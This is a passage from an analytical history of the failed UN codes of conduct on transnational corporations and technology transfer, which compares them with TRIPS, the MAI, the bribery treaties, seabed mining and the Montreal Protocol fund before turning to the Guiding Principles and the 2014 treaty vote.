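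After that the formal talks almost stopped. The special session met for one day in April 1986 and one day in April 1987, and then not again until May 1990. The United Nations (1987) called for another session "at the earliest possible time", but wanted the chairman, Miguel Marín-Bosch of Mexico, to consult governments and prepare a new draft first. He circulated the new draft in 1988. In May 1989 ECOSOC (1989), the UN's Economic and Social Council, asked him to intensify his consultations so that negotiations could resume by the end of 1990 if possible. The Centre organised informal meetings of negotiators and lawyers at Montreux in 1986 and The Hague in 1989, but neither produced a breakthrough.

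The United States distanced itself from the Centre from about 1986, chiefly because the code might exempt state-owned firms. In 1987 the Heritage Foundation's *The Centre on Transnational Corporations* urged the American government to stop taking part in the Centre's work altogether. It argued that the code's supporters wanted state regulation of business, and quoted East German and Nigerian delegates on the need to regulate transnational firms. The complaint about state-owned firms applied more to the socialist countries' position than to the Centre, whose research covered both state-owned and private companies.

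Supporters of the code in the United States worried instead about indifference. John Kline, a specialist in international business at Georgetown University, told Congress in November 1989 that the talks might end simply because governments had lost interest now that the main crises were over. He called the remaining disputes "troubling ghosts of the past".

### The chairman's text of 1990

On 23 January 1990 the officers of the special session considered whether to suspend the negotiations, send the 1988 draft to ECOSOC for adoption unchanged, or try once more to finish. They chose to try once more, on the understanding that the text needed only minor changes and that the talks would end before July. The United Nations' *Progress made in the work on the code of conduct* (1991) describes what followed.

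Three days later the Western group listed the provisions it wanted to change, which covered international law, interference in internal affairs, national sovereignty, nationalisation, the settlement of disputes, national treatment and the transfer of payments. Most had been among the difficult subjects of 1983. The group also wanted to reopen some passages that delegates had already agreed, because the world had changed since they wrote them. One concerned Namibia, which became independent that March.

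Delegates then settled two old disputes in informal talks. They agreed on a rule against interference in politics, the subject that had brought transnational corporations before the UN in 1972. They also agreed on a standard of compensation for nationalised property, provided they could find a satisfactory way to refer to international law. The definition of a transnational corporation now covered firms of any country and any form of ownership, as Western governments had always demanded.

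American negotiators nevertheless brought new objections to a meeting in April, according to Collins, a consultant for an international consumer federation that supported the code. The special session met for the last time on 24 May 1990 and could not agree. Near the end, Marín-Bosch asked the Western delegations for wording they could accept on the outstanding issues. He put their wording, especially the British and American delegates' suggestions, into his draft and sent it to ECOSOC a week later.

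The United States and Britain rejected this text too. Marín-Bosch recalled that for them the code, even as amended, "did not smell right". Sauvant concludes that they no longer wanted a code in any form, because they associated it with the New International Economic Order. They refused a draft that contained their own wording, which supports his conclusion. However, the version Collins described that June still sent disputes to national authorities, while the United States wanted a binding international procedure. If the final text kept that clause, one substantial American demand remained unmet.

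The Group of 77 might have rejected the text as well. Collins reported that its members strongly opposed a sentence requiring states to fulfil "their obligations under international law". Accepting it would have meant conceding the point they had contested since the talks began. Marín-Bosch had predicted support from an overwhelming majority of countries in every group, but he later told Sauvant that he never found out what the Group of 77 thought. He saw no need to ask once the Americans and the British had said no and the Eastern group had not responded.

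ECOSOC passed the draft to the General Assembly without adopting it. On 21 December 1990 the Assembly unanimously approved a resolution, *Code of Conduct on Transnational Corporations* (1990), asking the Assembly's President to hold intensive consultations. In the resolution, the Assembly confirmed that governments had reached "substantial understanding" on the contents and said it looked forward to adopting the code at the next year's session.

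### The cable and the formal close

The United States had joined that unanimous decision. Three months later, in March 1991, the State Department sent its embassies a cable asking them to help end the talks. American officials wrote that the code was "a relic of another era" and did not reflect the current policies of many developing countries. They wanted embassies to approach host governments and "quietly build a consensus against further negotiations". They stressed that diplomats should speak to the officials responsible for investment and avoid those responsible for UN affairs.

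That instruction was shrewd because officials who handled UN affairs had defended the Group of 77's positions for years, while their colleagues in investment agencies had the job of attracting foreign companies. The cable clearly shows what Washington intended, but not how much it achieved, because many governments already had their own reasons to lose interest.

The General Assembly's President held one round of consultations in September 1991 and another from 21 to 23 July 1992, under Farooq Sobhan of Bangladesh. The United Nations' *Report of the Economic and Social Council* (1992) records that delegations thought "no consensus was possible on the draft code at present". They wanted a fresh approach, perhaps guidelines on foreign investment, because the world economy had changed and governments now considered it very important to encourage investment. Sobhan told Sauvant more bluntly that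 neither the developed nor the developing countries wanted to go on negotiating.

The UN abolished the Centre in the same year. In April 1991, the United Nations' *Proposed Programme Budget for the Biennium 1992-1993* (1991) still included a separate budget for it. Hansen's term as executive director ended in 1992, and by that September a division of the UN's Department of Economic and Social Development had taken over the Centre's work, which later moved to UNCTAD. The closure removed the office that had done the most to keep the talks going, but it came too late to have caused their failure, because the chairman's text had failed two years earlier.

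The formal close attracted little notice. On 29 July 1993 the Council passed a resolution, ECOSOC's *Strengthening the role of the Commission on Transnational Corporations* (1993), which mostly concerned the Commission's future and reaffirmed that the Commission was still needed. In paragraph 14 the Council endorsed a text that only took note of the results of Sobhan's consultations.

The talks ended gradually, so sources give different end dates. The last formal negotiating session was in May 1990, but the Assembly asked for more consultations that December. Delegations admitted in July 1992 that they could not agree, and the Centre closed that year. Sauvant treats the rejection of the 1990 text as the practical end and the resolution of July 1993 as the formal end.

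### Patents move to the trade talks

The UN conference on the technology code did not meet again after June 1985. A related negotiation, to revise the Paris Convention of 1883, had also stalled. The convention is the main treaty on patents and trade marks, and the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency, administers it. It requires member countries to give inventors from other member countries the same protection as their own inventors. Developing countries had sought a revision since the 1970s, partly to make it easier to license a patent to a local firm if the owner was not using it in their country. Raghavan (1989), in *Technology*, blamed the deadlock in both negotiations mainly on the United States and other large industrial countries, which he said were protecting their corporations.

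These countries wanted stronger patents, and the United States used access to its market to get them. In October 1988, for example, it imposed 100 per cent tariffs on some Brazilian goods because Brazil did not grant patents on medicines. A developing country that wanted looser international rules on technology now had to consider the trade it might lose with its largest customer.

Western governments also took the subject to the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the trade treaty that preceded the World Trade Organization (WTO). In September 1986 its members opened a new set of negotiations, the Uruguay Round. According to the US State Department's *United States Participation in the UN* (1991), this was the first round to include intellectual property (patents, trade marks, copyright and similar rights), services and investment in a single negotiation. The European Community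 and the United States wanted worldwide standards for intellectual property, enforced through GATT's procedures for settling trade disputes.

The Group of 77 tried to bring the discussion back to UNCTAD. At a committee meeting there in January 1989, the group's spokesman, Luis Luna of Colombia, called the proposed standards a device to serve the trade interests of industrial countries and their corporations. He asked those countries to finish the technology code and revise the Paris Convention instead. He also complained that the flow of technology to developing countries had slowed further during the 1980s. Spain, speaking for the European Community, replied that flows to some countries had been abnormally high in the 1970s, so a slowdown was not necessarily bad. The Community also thought it would not be useful for the committee to discuss specific questions being negotiated in the Uruguay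 Round.

Developing countries supported the technology code for longer than the corporate code. Raghavan (1991) reported that in April 1991, a month after the American cable, the Group of 77 told the same committee that the campaign for stronger patents had made international standards for technology transfer urgent. Its spokesman, Marcelo Vargas of Mexico, admitted that how much technology its members could attract had depended more on their lack of finance than on their own laws. A Chinese delegate expected competition among corporations to give suppliers even more bargaining power in the 1990s. Both described a weaker position than the Andean governments had held twenty years earlier, when they rejected contracts.

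At UNCTAD's eighth conference, held in Cartagena, Colombia, in 1992, governments recognised that "the conditions do not currently exist" for full agreement on the code. They left UNCTAD's board free to resume work if their views converged. The UN General Assembly's *International code of conduct on the transfer of technology* (1993), a resolution adopted in December 1992, repeated the finding and asked UNCTAD's Secretary-General to report again in 1995.

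### The competition test becomes treaty law

By the time he reported, the Uruguay Round had settled the main dispute. Its Final Act of 15 April 1994 created the WTO and included the Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS). TRIPS required WTO members to grant and enforce patents and other rights to a common minimum standard. It also incorporated the main rules of the Paris Convention and added to them, so developing countries, which had wanted more flexible patent rules, got stronger ones.

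In Article 40 of TRIPS, WTO members agree that some licensing practices that restrain competition can harm trade and hinder the spread of technology. A country may therefore specify in its own laws which licensing terms are abuses "having an adverse effect on competition in the relevant market", and act against them. The article's three examples are exclusive grant-backs, clauses that stop the buyer from challenging the supplier's patents, and coercive package licensing, which forces a buyer to take unwanted licences to get the one it wants. All three resemble practices on the technology code's list of fourteen.

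Western governments had proposed the same condition about competition for the code. Because of it, Article 40 does not cover an export ban like the paint maker's when several other firms already sell similar paint nearby, even though the buyer's country loses exports. Article 40 also has no separate rule for related parties, so it does not cover most agreements between a parent company and its subsidiary. Western delegations had sought that result in the last nights of the 1985 conference.

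UNCTAD's *Negotiations on an International Code of Conduct on the Transfer of Technology* (1995), the Secretary-General's report, concluded that TRIPS had ended the long debate between the competition test and the development test. Developing countries did gain something from TRIPS, which was the first binding international agreement to contain rules on restrictive practices in licences. But Article 40 only permits governments to act against such practices, while other parts of TRIPS require them to protect the owners of technology. Developing countries had lost ground, as Carlos Correa had warned in 1987 that they could if the subject moved to trade negotiations.

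National policies had moved the same way. UNCTAD found that many developing countries had relaxed their laws on technology transfer to attract investment. Their governments now paid less attention to contract clauses and more to making collaboration between companies work. Most developed countries had also changed their competition laws or how they enforced them, to encourage innovation.

The Secretary-General therefore proposed in September 1995 that governments formally suspend the negotiations on the draft code. Alternatively, the General Assembly could close the discussion and publish what the conference had achieved. He also suggested inviting a group of eminent persons from government, business and universities to study the subject again, much as the UN had done with multinational corporations in 1972.

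## Explanations of the failure, tested against other negotiations

Negotiators, officials and critics have blamed the failure of the two codes on conflicting interests, better alternatives, bad timing, American and British hostility, poor design, and the developing countries' own loss of interest. Each of these played some part, so it is hard to tell from the codes' history alone which mattered most. Comparing the codes with other negotiations helps, because some succeeded despite conditions blamed for the codes' failure, and others failed without those conditions.

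### Conflicting interests

The simplest explanation is that host governments wanted to keep their freedom to regulate foreign firms and home governments wanted to limit it. They had already split over compensation in the 1974 vote on the Charter, before drafting of the corporate code began, and in 1990 they were still arguing about the place of international law. Sauvant writes that negotiators "never managed to reconcile, or did not want to reconcile" their interests.

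Pahuja and Saunders's *Rival Worlds and the place of the Corporation in International Law* interprets the struggles over international law between 1955 and 1974 as encounters between rival ways of making a world, each with its own account of what law is and what a corporation is. If this reading is right, a Western lawyer who insisted on "international law" and a Latin American lawyer who insisted on "international obligations" disagreed about more than the price of a mine, and better drafting would not have resolved their disagreement.

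Governments' later actions count against the strongest form of this view. Latin American countries that had rejected international arbitration on principle for a century accepted it in bilateral treaties within a few years, once they hoped to gain investment. Their position evidently depended on what they were offered. The conflict was real, but it probably made agreement difficult rather than impossible.

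### Alternatives to agreement

A party's outside option is what it can obtain without the agreement under negotiation. Sauvant argues that bilateral investment treaties helped defeat the corporate code by giving Western investors what they wanted without it. From 1988, companies could also buy political risk insurance from a new World Bank agency. The trade talks that produced TRIPS similarly helped defeat the technology code by offering an alternative to it.

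Bilateral treaties and the Uruguay Round cannot have caused either deadlock. The draft code on corporations stopped advancing in May 1983, when bilateral treaties were still few and mostly weak, and the conference on technology transfer broke up in 1985, a year before the Uruguay Round began. But they later removed the reasons for ending the deadlocks.

A broader version of the explanation, that in 1983 both sides could do without a code, avoids this problem. Western companies could invest in other rich countries, as they mostly did already, and a technology supplier that disliked a buyer's terms could keep its technology. Host governments could rely on their own laws instead. The West's position improved from then on.

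### The opportunity around 1980

Sauvant believes governments may have missed a chance to agree on a comprehensive code. If one was ever possible, he thinks, it was at the end of the 1970s and in the first two years of the 1980s. At the time, public criticism of transnational corporations was strong, several Western governments were close to the trade unions, and OPEC's success still gave developing countries confidence.

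Sauvant has in mind a voluntary code with a modest follow-up procedure that governments could have strengthened over time, as they did at the OECD. He suggests that negotiators should perhaps have tackled the hardest subjects first, while the pressure was greatest.

They were far from ready, however. In March 1980 the working group had agreed on only five provisions, none of them about the treatment of investors. A more basic objection is that the confidence that brought Western governments into the negotiations also made developing countries less willing to concede what those governments wanted. By the late 1980s many developing countries were prepared to promise investors good treatment, but the West no longer needed a code to get it. The two sides' willingness to compromise peaked about a decade apart. The theory fits the technology code even less well, since that negotiation came closest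 to success in 1985.

### Opposition in Washington and London

The best evidence that American and British opposition ended the corporate talks is that in 1990 both governments rejected a text that contained their own wording. In its 1991 cable, the American government asked embassies to help end the project. Sauvant writes that some other developed countries also disliked the code by then and "conveniently left the lead to the United States".

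In May 1987 Alan Keyes, the assistant secretary of state responsible for international organisations, told a committee of Congress that the United States had supported a code from the beginning. He said the code had to cover all transnational corporations, be voluntary, and recognise investors' rights. By 1990 the draft largely met these conditions, but the United States still refused it, which fits Sauvant's view that it no longer wanted any code.

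Opposition of that kind could also weaken a code that governments had already adopted. Sauvant reports that from the mid-1980s, and especially in the 1990s, fewer complaints reached the OECD committee that oversaw the Guidelines. The Guidelines seemed nearly dead until governments revised them in 2000. A UN code adopted in 1980 might have been neglected in the same way, and fewer governments might have wanted to revive it.

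### Would the code have deterred investment?

Some opponents thought the failure was no loss. The Heritage Foundation argued in 1987 that the code "does nothing for development" and reinforced the myth that regulation helps poor countries. Its earlier paper, *Multinationals*, claimed that the developing countries with the most attractive conditions for investors almost always received more private money. On this view, a code based on suspicion of foreign firms would have driven away the capital that poor countries lacked. The American government's cable implied something similar by describing the code as the product of a time when people viewed foreign investment with concern.

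There was little evidence that regulation deterred investors. The Heritage Foundation quoted a study by the UN Centre on Transnational Corporations that found no overall response from investors to the better conditions developing countries were offering. It called this conclusion erroneous, but cited only the World Bank's finding that free trade policies raised growth, which doesn't show how investors respond to such conditions. The debt crisis was keeping investors away in those years whatever governments did, so the period is a poor test of either view. The draft code would also have added little to the constraints on investors, because its rules for firms went only slightly further than the OECD's and any host government could already impose stricter ones. Its provisions on how governments should treat firms would have reassured investors, if governments had agreed on them.

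Kline, a Georgetown specialist, gave the fullest reply in *International regulation of transnational business*. He argued that the code's failure left a patchwork of partial agreements that overlapped on some subjects and ignored others, and left developing countries at the margins of talks that would shape their future. He also expected trouble from thousands of new, smaller transnational firms that had no codes of their own and were under pressure to make quick profits.

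This forecast was partly right. Investors had brought at least 568 known claims under investment treaties by the end of 2013, according to Sauvant, while no comparable system let host countries enforce duties on investors. The UN code probably would not have changed this, because a voluntary text could not have stopped governments from signing binding treaties.

### Developing countries lose interest

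By 1992 developing countries no longer wanted the corporate code either. The debt crisis was one reason, but Sauvant also points to a longer change in strategy. Many governments that had tried to replace imports with local products turned to exporting, as several East Asian countries had done with great success. Exporters needed foreign companies that could get their goods into rich markets. Governments made 1,641 changes to their investment rules in the 1990s, and about 95 per cent of them favoured investors.

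The Group of 77's unity had weakened earlier than the speeches suggested. Keyes complained in 1987 that moderate developing countries had accepted American principles in bilateral treaties but would not break with the "more extreme" ones at the UN. He had an interest in portraying the group as divided, but some developing countries had in fact signed such treaties.

This better explains why nobody rescued the corporate code in 1990 than why negotiations deadlocked in 1983. It also applies more to the corporate code than to the technology code, which the Group of 77 was still defending in 1991. Developing countries could still unite when new rules threatened to bind them. They later resisted WTO negotiations on investment, partly because they feared trade penalties if they broke an investment agreement.

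### Poor design

The corporate code tried to cover almost every dealing between firms and governments. Its drafters began with too little preparation, as their chairman Sten Niklasson complained, and without a decision on whether the code would be binding. Marino Baldi, the Swiss negotiator, thought comprehensive investment agreements were generally very hard to conclude. Sauvant adds that negotiations under the General Assembly become politicised more easily than those elsewhere.

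He does not think poor preparation was decisive, and he repeats this in the IHRB essay. Governments had the same limited experience when they agreed on most of the rules for firms and on the narrower codes at the OECD, the ILO and UNCTAD. Poor preparation did more harm in the technical clauses on the treatment of investors.

The codes also needed to be broad, because a code that covered only firms or only host governments would have left out one side of the exchange. The question of whether the codes would be legally binding cannot explain the deadlock either, because delegates still could not agree once most of them expected both codes to be voluntary.

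### The Multilateral Agreement on Investment

In May 1995 the OECD countries opened negotiations on a treaty that avoided most of the UN code's problems. The Multilateral Agreement on Investment was to open member countries further to each other's investors and protect those investors once they had arrived. It would be binding, and investors could take governments to arbitration. The Group of 77 and the socialist countries were absent as blocs, the United States had pressed strongly for the talks, and officials had prepared for four years. Henderson (1999), a former head of the OECD's economics department, concludes in *The Multilateral Agreement on Investment* that a lack of technical preparation did not cause the talks' failure.

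Ministers expected to finish in 1997, but negotiators missed that deadline. The United States wanted effective arbitration. It also wanted to limit the exceptions Europeans claimed for film and other cultural industries and for preferences within the European Community. The Europeans wanted to restrain American laws that punished foreign companies for doing business in Cuba or Iran, and to make the treaty bind the American states. Neither side could give the other much of what it wanted. Meanwhile, governments kept adding to their lists of national exceptions, and companies lost interest as the treaty came to offer little new access to markets. Companies had also hoped the treaty would cover taxation, but governments excluded it.

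In August 1997, someone leaked the draft on the Internet, and campaigners in more than half of the OECD countries organised against it. When an Australian parliamentary committee asked for comments in March 1998, it received some 792 submissions, most of them hostile or worried. The clause on indirect expropriation especially alarmed the campaigners, because under it a government might have to compensate a company for a regulation that sharply reduced the value of its business. They cited the Ethyl Corporation, an American company that had sued Canada under the North American Free Trade Agreement after the Canadian parliament banned trade in its fuel additive on health and environmental grounds.

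France withdrew from the talks in October 1998. Its prime minister, Lionel Jospin, said the draft raised fundamental problems for state sovereignty. A commission he had consulted wanted to remove the clause on indirect expropriation and let only governments, not investors, start disputes. The talks ended that December.

Henderson favoured freer investment and had little patience with the campaigners, but he thinks disagreements among the governments probably did more damage than the protests. The negotiators had already missed their first deadline before the leak, which supports his view. UNCTAD's *Lessons from the MAI* (1999) adds that OECD countries had no serious problem protecting investments among themselves. Fewer than a tenth of the world's 1,700 or so bilateral investment treaties linked two of them. One negotiator remarked that "the success of the negotiations would have the same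 result as their failure".

The French objections resembled those of the Group of 77 in the 1970s. Rich countries had demanded arbitration when they expected only poor countries to be sued. Once companies began to sue Canada, several rich countries started to share the concerns of countries that host foreign investment. The conflict at the centre of the UN code therefore did not depend on the division between North and South, although that division made it worse.

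### Bribery

In 1977 the United States became the first country to ban its companies from bribing foreign officials. Spahn (2015), in *International Bribery*, cites estimates that before other rich countries adopted similar rules, American firms lost between $45 billion and $80 billion in contracts to rivals that paid bribes, mainly European ones. The figures are rough because such losses can't be observed directly, but they show how much American companies believed they stood to lose.

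The American government tried to spread the rule through the UN by proposing an agreement on illicit payments. The proposal reached the General Assembly in 1979 and went no further, because neither the developing countries nor the other developed ones strongly supported it. It covered one subject and had the backing of the most powerful country, so neither breadth nor American opposition can explain its failure. The other exporting countries had little reason to give up an advantage, and some let their companies deduct foreign bribes from taxable income.

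American companies spent the next decade trying to soften the law at home. In the 1990s they supported an international rule instead, and the United States raised the subject at the OECD, whose members were home to most of the competing bidders. In December 1997 governments signed a convention requiring each country to make bribing foreign officials a crime. It came into force in February 1999.

Brewster (2017) argues that the treaty gave American prosecutors the legitimacy to pursue foreign companies as well as American ones, so enforcing the American law no longer put American firms at a disadvantage. By the time Brewster wrote, foreign companies had received seven of the ten largest penalties under the law.

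European governments could have let their companies go on paying bribes, as they had in 1979, so outside options do not fully explain why they signed. Abbott and Snidal (2002), in *Values and Interests*, argue that explaining the anti-corruption treaties requires moral values as well as material interests. This seems right, because a government can argue in public that its own courts should decide the price of a nationalised mine, but it will struggle to defend bribery once voters take notice.

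The UN then returned to the subject. The General Assembly adopted a Convention against Corruption on 31 October 2003, and by 2012 it had 165 parties, according to Spahn's *Implementing Global Anti-Bribery Norms*. The treaty was broader than the 1979 proposal. It also required countries to help return stolen public money that officials had hidden abroad, which gave developing countries a direct interest in it. The main exporting countries gave up little, because the OECD convention already bound them.

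### Technology for seabed mining

The closest precedent for compulsory technology transfer comes from the law of the sea. Lumps of rock rich in nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese lie on the deep ocean floor, outside any country's territory. A UN conference that ran from 1973 to 1982 produced a treaty on almost every use of the oceans, including mining these rocks. Under the treaty, an International Seabed Authority would license mining companies, and its own company, the Enterprise, would mine alongside them.

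The Enterprise had no technology, so article 5 of Annex III to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea required every licensed miner to promise to supply it with the technology the miner used, on "fair and reasonable commercial terms", if the Enterprise could not buy an equivalent on the open market. The duty also covered developing countries mining the sites reserved for them, and would last until ten years after the Enterprise began commercial production. This went further than anything in UNCTAD's technology code, which dealt mainly with the terms of sales that companies chose to make.

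The conference adopted the convention on 30 April 1982 by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against it, and Britain and West Germany abstained and then declined to sign. President Reagan had named the compulsory transfer of private technology among his objections.

Developing countries did have something to trade at the law of the sea conference. Naval powers wanted secure passage through straits and coastal waters, and the conference had tied those rights to the rules on seabed mining in a single package. But in March 1983 Reagan announced that the United States would follow the convention's navigation rules as existing custom, without joining the treaty or accepting its mining rules. Several industrial countries also passed laws to license their own seabed miners and agreed to respect one another's claims.

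Metal prices stayed low, and by the early 1990s nobody had mined the deep seabed commercially. The convention was about to come into force with hardly any industrial countries in it, so it would lack most of the money and technology it relied on. On 28 July 1994 the General Assembly adopted an agreement that rewrote the mining rules, under which article 5 "shall not apply". The Enterprise would have to buy technology on the market or obtain it through joint ventures, and if that failed, the Authority could only ask miners and their governments to help. Germany joined the convention that year and Britain in 1997.

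The developing countries won the vote and secured the treaty, yet they never obtained any technology through its technology-transfer clause. Their votes could create the obligation, but the companies that owned the technology were based in countries that did not join the treaty.

### The ozone fund

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, governments agreed to cut CFC use, and developing countries were allowed an extra ten years. China and India did not join. They used few CFCs at the time, but both expected hundreds of millions of people to buy refrigerators. If those refrigerators contained CFCs, the cuts in rich countries would achieve much less.

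China and India wanted money and technology in return for joining. In London in June 1990, the parties agreed to create a Multilateral Fund, although the United States had opposed a new fund only weeks earlier. The fund would pay developing countries' "agreed incremental costs", the extra cost of avoiding ozone-depleting chemicals. For example, if an ordinary refrigerator factory cost $4 million and an ozone-safe one $5 million, the fund could pay the $1 million difference. Rich countries promised $160 million over three years, rising to $240 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

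The amended Protocol also required each party to take every practicable step to transfer substitutes and related technology "under fair and most favourable conditions". It stated that developing countries' ability to meet their obligations would depend on this help. Developing countries held half the seats on the committee that ran the fund, and decisions needed a majority from both developing and developed countries. Western countries had refused to let a UN majority judge their companies, but they accepted a committee in which neither group could outvote the other.

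Several conditions favoured the Montreal Protocol. A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and some of them expected to profit from selling the replacements. The Protocol also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, which gave China and India a reason to join. Above all, rich countries could not protect their own people from ultraviolet light unless the large developing countries cooperated.

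Governments dealt with the cost of substitutes more fully than with access to them. The fund paid for equipment, training and licences but did not force companies to share patents. Indian manufacturers later complained that foreign owners of the substitutes asked too much for licences or refused to grant them.

### What the comparison supports

In the table, "the stronger side" means the countries that were home to most of the firms, capital or technology. Rich countries negotiated the investment agreement and the OECD bribery convention mainly among themselves, so neither had a clear weaker side.

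| Negotiation | Result | Did both sides gain? | Did the stronger side have an outside option? | Was the scope narrow? | Did the weaker side hold something the stronger needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate code, 1977–1993 | Failed | Little, because each concession was costly | Yes, and it improved | No | Some raw materials in the 1970s, less later |
| Technology code, 1975–1995 | Failed | Somewhat | Yes, suppliers could refuse to sell | Fairly | Little beyond its markets |
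| Multilateral Agreement on Investment, 1995–1998 | Failed | Little | Yes, existing rules and courts | No | No clear weaker side |
| Bribery at the UN, 1979 | Failed | Mainly the United States | Yes, rival exporters could go on paying | Yes | Little |
| Bribery at the OECD, 1997 | Binding treaty | Yes, if all complied | Yes, but voters disliked it | Yes | No clear weaker side |
| Bribery at the UN, 2003 | Binding treaty | Yes | Partly, through the OECD treaty | Fairly | Yes, help with investigations |
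| Seabed technology, 1982 | Binding clause, removed in 1994 | No | Yes, national mining licences | No, part of a very broad treaty | Consent on navigation, which proved unnecessary |
| Ozone fund, 1990 | Binding amendment | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, control over their future use of CFCs |

Outside options, including doing without an agreement, explain the results best. The rich countries paid for technology in the one case where they could not get what they wanted alone. In the seabed case they could get it alone, and the developing countries lost the clause. The main exception is the OECD bribery convention, which suggests that public disapproval can make an outside option unattractive even when it remains profitable.

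The conflict of interests is still part of the explanation, but a weaker one. Rich and poor countries also disagreed about who should pay for protecting the ozone layer, and funding resolved that disagreement. Neither UN code came with a fund to compensate countries for their concessions.

Poor design appears to have been a lesser cause. Narrow scope helped in the ozone and OECD bribery talks, but the bribery proposal of 1979 failed despite its narrow scope, and governments adopted the law of the sea convention despite its enormous size. The investment agreement failed despite four years of preparation. Legal status seems to have mattered least, since both the successes and the failures include binding and voluntary texts once one counts the narrower codes of 1976 to 1981.

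American support was not enough in 1979 or in the 1990s. American refusal was more powerful, but the seabed case suggests that it mainly affected whether an agreement worked, rather than whether the UN could adopt one. The corporate code was more vulnerable to refusal because it needed consensus, so American and British opposition explains how it ended in 1990 and 1991. That opposition may also have contributed to the deadlock of 1983, when Reagan and Thatcher were both in office, but the dispute over compensation began before either government took office.

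These cases cannot prove any of these explanations. There are about as many explanations as negotiations, and the results were known before anyone chose the cases. Several entries in the table are judgements, and someone who knows that a negotiation failed will more readily conclude that the stronger side had a good alternative. The cases also influenced one another. The Reagan administration was fighting the seabed clause while it negotiated both codes, and the UN's second attempt on bribery built on the OECD's success.

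The order of events within the corporate talks is firmer evidence. Governments disagreed about compensation in 1974, stopped making formal progress in 1983, and gained their best alternatives to a code afterwards. Conflicting interests therefore probably caused the deadlock, and better alternatives and developing countries' changed priorities probably made it permanent. Sauvant's missed-opportunity explanation is harder to judge. Governments could probably have adopted a weak voluntary code around 1980, much as they adopted the Set. Showing that they could also have agreed on the treatment of investors would require papers from both Western and Group of 77 capitals in which officials were willing to give way on compensation or international law.

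## UN efforts on business conduct and technology transfer since 2000

When the UN returned to business conduct, it at first avoided negotiations between governments. In January 1999 Kofi Annan, the Secretary-General, asked business leaders at Davos to help give "a human face to the global market". The resulting programme, the Global Compact, opened in July 2000. Governments had to face their old disagreements again only when others proposed legal duties for companies or a claim on the companies' technology.

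### The Global Compact and the Norms

A company joins the Compact when its chief executive writes to the Secretary-General and commits the firm to a short list of principles on human rights, labour, the environment and, since 2004, fighting corruption. Members publish a yearly progress report. The Compact's office expels those that fail to report, but it does not judge whether a firm has behaved well. More than 20,000 companies now take part.

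The principles came from declarations that governments had already adopted, so delegates had no new text to dispute. The principles also left out most of what developing countries had asked for in 1974. None of them commits a firm to following national development plans, reinvesting its profits or renegotiating old contracts.

Meanwhile, the Sub-Commission on the Promotion and Protection of Human Rights, a UN panel of 26 independent experts, was drafting much stricter rules. In August 2003 it approved the Norms on the Responsibilities of Transnational Corporations and Other Business Enterprises with Regard to Human Rights. The Norms would have obliged companies to promote, respect and protect human rights within their "spheres of activity and influence". The UN would have monitored companies, and they would have owed reparation to people they harmed. The International Chamber of Commerce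 and the main international employers' organisation campaigned against the text, arguing that it transferred governments' duties to private firms.

In April 2004 the Sub-Commission's parent body, the 53-government Commission on Human Rights, decided without a vote that it had not requested the draft, that the draft had "no legal standing", and that the Sub-Commission should not use it to monitor anyone. Developing countries had enough seats to resist this decision but let it pass. Something similar had happened in 1985, when the expert advisers on the corporate code agreed on wording that no government had instructed them to accept.

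### Why the Guiding Principles won consensus

A year later the Commission asked Annan to appoint a special representative on business and human rights. He chose John Ruggie, a Harvard political scientist who had helped design the Global Compact. Ruggie soon rejected the Norms for their "doctrinal excesses". He thought they gave companies almost the same duties as states and relied on the vague idea of "influence" to divide those duties between them. A government could then blame a company for failing to provide what the government itself owed its people.

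Ruggie's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights set out separate roles for states and companies. States have a duty to protect people against abuses by companies, and companies have a responsibility to respect human rights by avoiding harm and addressing harm they are involved in. Victims need access to a remedy, through courts or other procedures. To meet its responsibility, a company should carry out due diligence by looking for risks to people in its operations and business relationships, acting on what it finds, checking whether the action worked, and reporting on it.

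The Human Rights Council, which had replaced the Commission in 2006, endorsed the 31 principles without a vote on 16 June 2011. The resolution's sponsors were Argentina, India, Nigeria, Norway and Russia, which had belonged to three opposing blocs in the 1970s.

The principles won support partly because they state that they create no new obligations in international law, so no government had to change its laws or defend its companies before a tribunal. It also helped that Ruggie held 47 consultations over six years and then presented a finished text, which the Council could endorse or reject but did not negotiate line by line. Business organisations that had opposed the Norms supported him, perhaps partly because they had seen the Norms as a worse alternative.

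A further reason is that by 2011 bilateral treaties protected Western investors, so their governments did not ask for the provisions on the treatment of investors that had blocked the corporate code. Host governments could therefore endorse standards for foreign firms without addressing compensation or arbitration.

Human Rights Watch complained that the Council had endorsed a world in which companies are "encouraged, but not obliged" to respect human rights. Ecuador joined the consensus with reservations, and two years later it called for a treaty.

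### The vote of June 2014

Ecuador and South Africa drafted a resolution to set up a working group that would write a legally binding instrument on transnational corporations. On 26 June 2014 the UN Human Rights Council adopted it by 20 votes to 14, with 13 abstentions.

| Regional group | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 2 | 0 | 6 |
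| Eastern Europe | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Western Europe and others | 0 | 7 | 0 |

China, India, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa voted in favour. The United States, Japan, South Korea and every member of the European Union on the Council voted against. No developing country opposed the resolution, but Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Peru abstained. Latin American governments had provided much of the legal theory behind the Group of 77's position on the corporate code, but only two of them, Cuba and Venezuela, voted for a treaty.

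A footnote to the resolution limited the treaty to businesses with a "transnational character" and excluded local companies. The treaty would have covered a foreign clothing brand, for example, but not the local owner of an unsafe factory that supplied it. European governments objected, as they had to the exemption for socialist state enterprises. Drafts since 2019 have covered all businesses, with particular attention to transnational ones, and expressly include state-owned enterprises. The dispute over state ownership, which took up years of the talks on the code, has nearly disappeared.

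### What the treaty's articles would change

Negotiators are arguing about cases like the one more than 1,800 Zambian villagers brought in England in 2015 against a copper-mining company and its London-based parent, Vedanta. The villagers said the mine had polluted their water and farmland. Vedanta argued that the case belonged in Zambia. In 2019 the UK Supreme Court let it continue in England, partly because the villagers had little prospect of finding the money and experienced lawyers they needed in Zambia. The companies later settled without admitting liability.

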